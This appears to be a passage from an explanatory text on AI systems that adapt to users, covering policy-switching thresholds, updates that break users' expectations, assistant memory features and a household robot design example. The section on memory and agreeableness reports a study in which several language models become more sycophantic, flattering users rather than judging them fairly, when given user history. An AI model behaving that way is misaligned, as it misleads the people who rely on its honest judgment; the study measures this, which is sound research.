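An AI can start with a policy that suits most people and move away from it only when it has good evidence about the individual. How much evidence it needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that switching away from the default gains $G$ with someone who prefers the alternative and loses $L$ with someone who doesn't. The AI should switch only if the probability $p$ that this person prefers the alternative satisfies

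$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the earlier example with two partner types, the probability that the partner follows convention B starts at 30% and rises to 63%, 87% and 96% after one, two and three B-like actions in a row. If a wrong switch does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for switching is 50%, and one action is enough. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and the AI should wait for two actions. If it does 19 times as much harm, the threshold is 95%, and the AI should wait for three.

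Designers can also limit what the AI can change. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a "Playbook" approach, in which people choose from a set of prepared behaviours, much as a sports coach calls a play. Each play leaves some details open, which the person can settle in advance or leave to the system. People find playbooks easy to understand, and in experiments those who used them had lower workloads, even in situations the plays did not anticipate.

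Designers can also tell people about changes. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises them to explain at the start what a product can and cannot do, how it may change and how the user can improve it. For later changes, Hatherley considers "update cards", short notes listing what is different in a new version. These would be impractical for a system that changes every other day. They would also describe the system in general, when the user may want to know why it has just treated one case differently. Both problems are worse for an agent that adapts continuously. Designers could release its changes in batches, so that there are fewer updates to explain and people have time to learn each version.

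What people are told about a system also affects how they experience it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people worked with language models that the researchers had oversold, undersold or described accurately. Whether the model met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but how well they did on the task did not. An announcement that oversells an improvement may therefore leave people disappointed with a system that has got better.

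The remaining option is to let people set the behaviour themselves. Human factors researchers call a system *adaptable* if its user decides how much of the task it takes over, and *adaptive* if the system decides. According to the National Academies, adaptable systems have generally done better on workload, performance and user preference in the few studies that compare the two. One likely reason is that people can prepare for changes they make themselves.

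But people may be too busy to change a setting when it matters most. Some US fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several pilots' lives. Designers cannot expect a pilot who has lost track of the ground to switch it on. They can combine the two approaches by letting people choose the system's usual behaviour and reserving automatic changes for emergencies.

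### An AI partner with settings

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested user-set behaviour in Overcooked. Their training method, Behavior Shaping, adds three personal rewards to the team's reward $r$:

$$r+\omega_1 d+\omega_2 o+\omega_3 p$$

Here $d$, $o$ and $p$ equal 1 when the agent itself delivers a dish, puts an onion in a pot or puts soup on a plate, and 0 otherwise. In every training episode, the agent receives newly drawn values for the weights $\omega$. It learns to make the deliveries when $\omega_1$ is positive and to leave them to its partner when $\omega_1$ is negative. After training, a person can change the agent's behaviour by changing the weights.

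Random weights also make the agent's training partners more varied, which should help it work with unfamiliar partners. In the first experiment, 59 people played 45-second rounds with this agent and with an ordinary self-play agent in all five kitchens. McDonald and Gonzalez set the weights to zero and hid them. Teams with the agent trained with random weights scored significantly higher in four kitchens, and most people preferred it there. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one player does all three of the rewarded jobs, so varying the weights did little to vary the other player's behaviour.

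The second experiment tested the settings themselves. Each of 116 people played in two kitchens, with three rounds in each for each version of the agent:

- *Controllable:* the person chose whether to encourage, discourage or leave neutral two behaviours, delivering dishes and putting onions in pots.
- *Fixed:* the person could see the settings, which were random, but could not change them.
- *Hidden:* the settings were also random, and the person could not see them.

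People rated the agent after each round on a scale with 21 steps. The table gives the differences from the hidden version, adjusted for the team's score, the kitchen and the settings:

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | +1.8 | +0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| **Controllable** | +2.1 | +1.6 | +1.4 |

Seeing the agent's settings was enough to make it seem more predictable, but people found it more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose the settings. Being able to choose raised enjoyment slightly more than delivering one extra dish did. When people picked a partner for a tenth and final round, they chose the controllable version most often.

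People liked both visible versions better when the agent seemed to follow its settings, and this mattered more when they had chosen the settings themselves.

In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other settings scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some points for a more predictable partner. But people had only three rounds to try settings in each kitchen, so they may not have known which scored best. They may also have chosen these settings because they wanted a job of their own.

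It is also hard to separate the pleasure of choosing from the benefit of settings that suit the person. Giving some participants settings that someone else had chosen would help. The experiment did not include an agent that inferred people's preferences, so it does not show whether people would rather set a partner's behaviour or have it adapt to them.

### Updates that break expectations

When developers release a better version of an AI system, its users may have to relearn when to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients, so a doctor who still trusts it with them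 may make worse decisions than before.

They tested this with online workers who classified 150 objects with the help of an AI. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from the AI, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. At first the AI was right 80% of the time and always failed on one kind of object, such as blue squares. After 75 objects, some workers got a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new version failed only on some of the same objects, such as small blue squares. For another, it failed on objects that the old version had got right.

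The payments show why the second kind of update does so much damage. Someone who knows the old version's weakness and accepts everything else earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new version gets all the blue squares right but fails on a different 15% of objects. If the person keeps their old habits, they earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. Once they have learned the new weakness, they earn 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents, only 0.2 more than before the update. If they keep the old habits for ten objects, they earn 30 cents less than they would have before the update, and they need another 150 objects to make that up after learning the new weakness.

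In the experiment, teams did worse with the update that introduced new errors than with no update, while the compatible update improved their scores.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version gets right}}$$

"Updates in Human-AI Teams" tested models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, training them first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always performed better overall, but the compatibility score $C$, the share of the first version's correct predictions that the second also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The paper proposes a training method that penalises errors more heavily on cases the old version got right. This can raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of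 accuracy, but making compatibility very high reduces accuracy more.

An update can also be compatible for one person but not for everyone. If a doctor never relied on the system for child patients, new errors about children will not mislead that doctor. Bansal and colleagues think tracking what each user relies on may be too difficult for a widely used system, so they aim to avoid new errors altogether. An assistant with a record of one person's work would be better able to track what that person relies on.

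*MUSCLE* (2024) applied a similar idea to language models. Its training method produced 40% fewer new errors than an ordinary update when updating Llama 1 to Llama 2. The reduction was only 1% to 5% for an update that improved performance much more.

In a later experiment, *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed an AI's explanations but kept its advice the same. People judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. They noticed when the explanations changed, but there was no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where people had some prior knowledge, they trusted the AI more or less depending on whether its new explanations fitted what they already believed. A change in explanations seems to affect people's opinion of a system more than how they use it.

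An update to one part of a language-model assistant may affect how people use the rest. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) carried their expectations of an AI from one task to the next, even when the tasks differed. People also seem to start exploring again after a major update. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and found that they began to vary how they phrased requests about as much as new users do. However, these people chose when to try the new model, and some may have tried it because they had new things to ask.

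### Assistants that remember their users

Language-model assistants now keep records of individual users across conversations. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves notes under separate topics during a chat. Anthropic explains that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take this into account in the next conversation. Each project has its own memory, which Claude combines with what it remembers from chats outside projects but not with the memories of other projects. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how users can also ask Claude to search their earlier chats for details it did not save as notes.

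In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude would use the same memory for chats and for tasks in its Cowork product. Users can read, edit and delete each topic, or pause memory. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, users can turn these on, for instance so that recipe suggestions allow for a gluten allergy, and Claude then shows a notice whenever it saves sensitive information.

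OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two kinds of memory in ChatGPT. *Saved memories* are details the user has asked it to keep. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, so someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when asking what to have for lunch. Users can turn each kind on or off. OpenAI warns that what ChatGPT takes from past chats can change as it updates which details it treats as useful. Users therefore have less control over this information than over saved memories.

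To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Depending on the user's settings, it may also use chats and saved memories to train its models, so what one person has taught the assistant could affect how it behaves with everyone.

These assistants have adaptive policies, and people can read at least part of the record those policies use. That is an advantage over the Overcooked agents, whose records of their partners are lists of numbers. But what people can read may be incomplete. A September 2026 guide by the software vendor AI Toolbox cites a statement from OpenAI that ChatGPT's memory summary may not cover everything its memory can draw on.

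### Does memory make an assistant too agreeable?

An assistant that remembers someone may tell them what they want to hear, a tendency called *sycophancy*. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday conversations between 38 students and a chatbot. They then gave five language models ten personal dilemmas from an online forum, where members had judged the writer of each dilemma to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

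The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversations, or with a short profile that a language model had extracted from those conversations. The table shows how often they gave sycophantic answers with no background, and the estimated change in percentage points with each kind of record:

| Model | No background | With full conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
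| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| **GPT 4.1 Mini** | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| **GPT 5.1** | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Much of this increase may have nothing to do with the individual. Three of the models became 5 to 15 points more agreeable after reading conversations that contained nothing about the user. In the two models that Jain and colleagues checked, how well the model understood the student's personality made no significant difference to its agreeableness.

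The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profiles. Giving the models the same instruction with a blank profile, or with somebody else's, would test this.

The models seemed to adapt to individuals when explaining political issues. Students rated on a four-point scale how closely the explanations matched their views. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference to the ratings overall, but it raised them by a quarter to half a point when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately.

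Jain and colleagues built the profiles themselves because they could not access the memory features of commercial assistants. Newer models may behave differently. The researchers advise designers to show which remembered details affected an answer and to let users reduce personalisation. They also argue that an assistant should use only the details that matter for the task.

Designing an assistant's memory is difficult because people want some facts to carry over between projects and others to stay within one. A customer complains in *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, that details from one project turn up in another. Restricting memory to a single project would stop this, but it would also cut off the saved memories that the customer needs in every project. This is one person's experience. Researchers could measure the problem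 by giving people similar tasks with memory on and off, then checking the quality of the work and how often irrelevant details appeared in it. The same experiment would show whether memory helps people get more done, which Jain and colleagues did not test.

### A household robot for a family with guests

Suppose a family of four buys a robot that carries things around the house, unloads the dishwasher and gives reminders. Friends come to dinner most weekends. The designers don't have to make a single choice for the whole robot, since its behaviours differ in who they affect and what a mistake would cost:

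| Behaviour | Who decides it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Passing people in the hallway** | The designers, who make it the same for everyone | Guests have to understand it, and a mistake could hurt someone |
| **Where to put the dishes** | The robot learns it slowly from the family | Households differ, and a misplaced bowl does little harm |
| **How close to come when handing something over** | Each family member sets it within safe limits | People differ and know what they like |
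| **Reminders about medicine** | The person concerned turns them on | The information is private |

In the hallway, the robot could always keep to its right and move over early, so that even a first-time guest can see where it is going. It would still stop for anyone in its way. The family will learn this habit within days, so they gain little from having the robot learn theirs. If it had a separate convention for each family member, a guest following two of the children down the hallway might see it pass one on the left and the other on the right.

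It makes more sense for the robot to learn where the dishes go, because the family will live with the result for years. The robot could begin with a sensible arrangement and change it after someone moves a bowl to the same new cupboard on two different days. If guests clear up on one evening in five, a robot that responds to every correction will often learn from people who may not know where the bowls go. With the two-day rule, the chance that guests made both corrections is about 1 in 25, assuming the evenings are unrelated. The robot should also keep these preferences separate from its general skills, since agents that trained further in one kitchen got worse at working in others, and the family may move.

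The robot could ask each person how close it should come when handing them things. Suppose its usual distance suits 80% of people, and being asked annoys people as much as one awkward handover. Asking prevents 0.2 awkward handovers per item on average, so it is worthwhile only for someone who will take more than five items from the robot. That includes everyone in the family but not a guest who will take two glasses of wine.

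Personal settings require the robot to recognise people. It could store the faces of family members who agree to this and treat everybody else as a guest, without keeping any record of them. A grandmother who visits every Sunday could ask to be added. The robot should use a personal setting only when it is nearly certain who it is facing, because it may come alarmingly close to a guest it mistakes for the father, whereas the opposite mistake only leaves it slightly further from the father than he likes.

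Reminders need a further rule, because the person who wants them may not want others to hear them. The robot could deliver them only when that person is alone, or send them to a phone when there are guests.

The manufacturer may later improve how the robot moves. Suppose it used to stop whenever someone approached, and the new version keeps moving and steers around them. Guests who have never met the robot have no habits to unlearn, but the children may be used to running straight at it. The manufacturer could keep the old behaviour at home, or announce the change and have the robot move slowly for the first few weeks.
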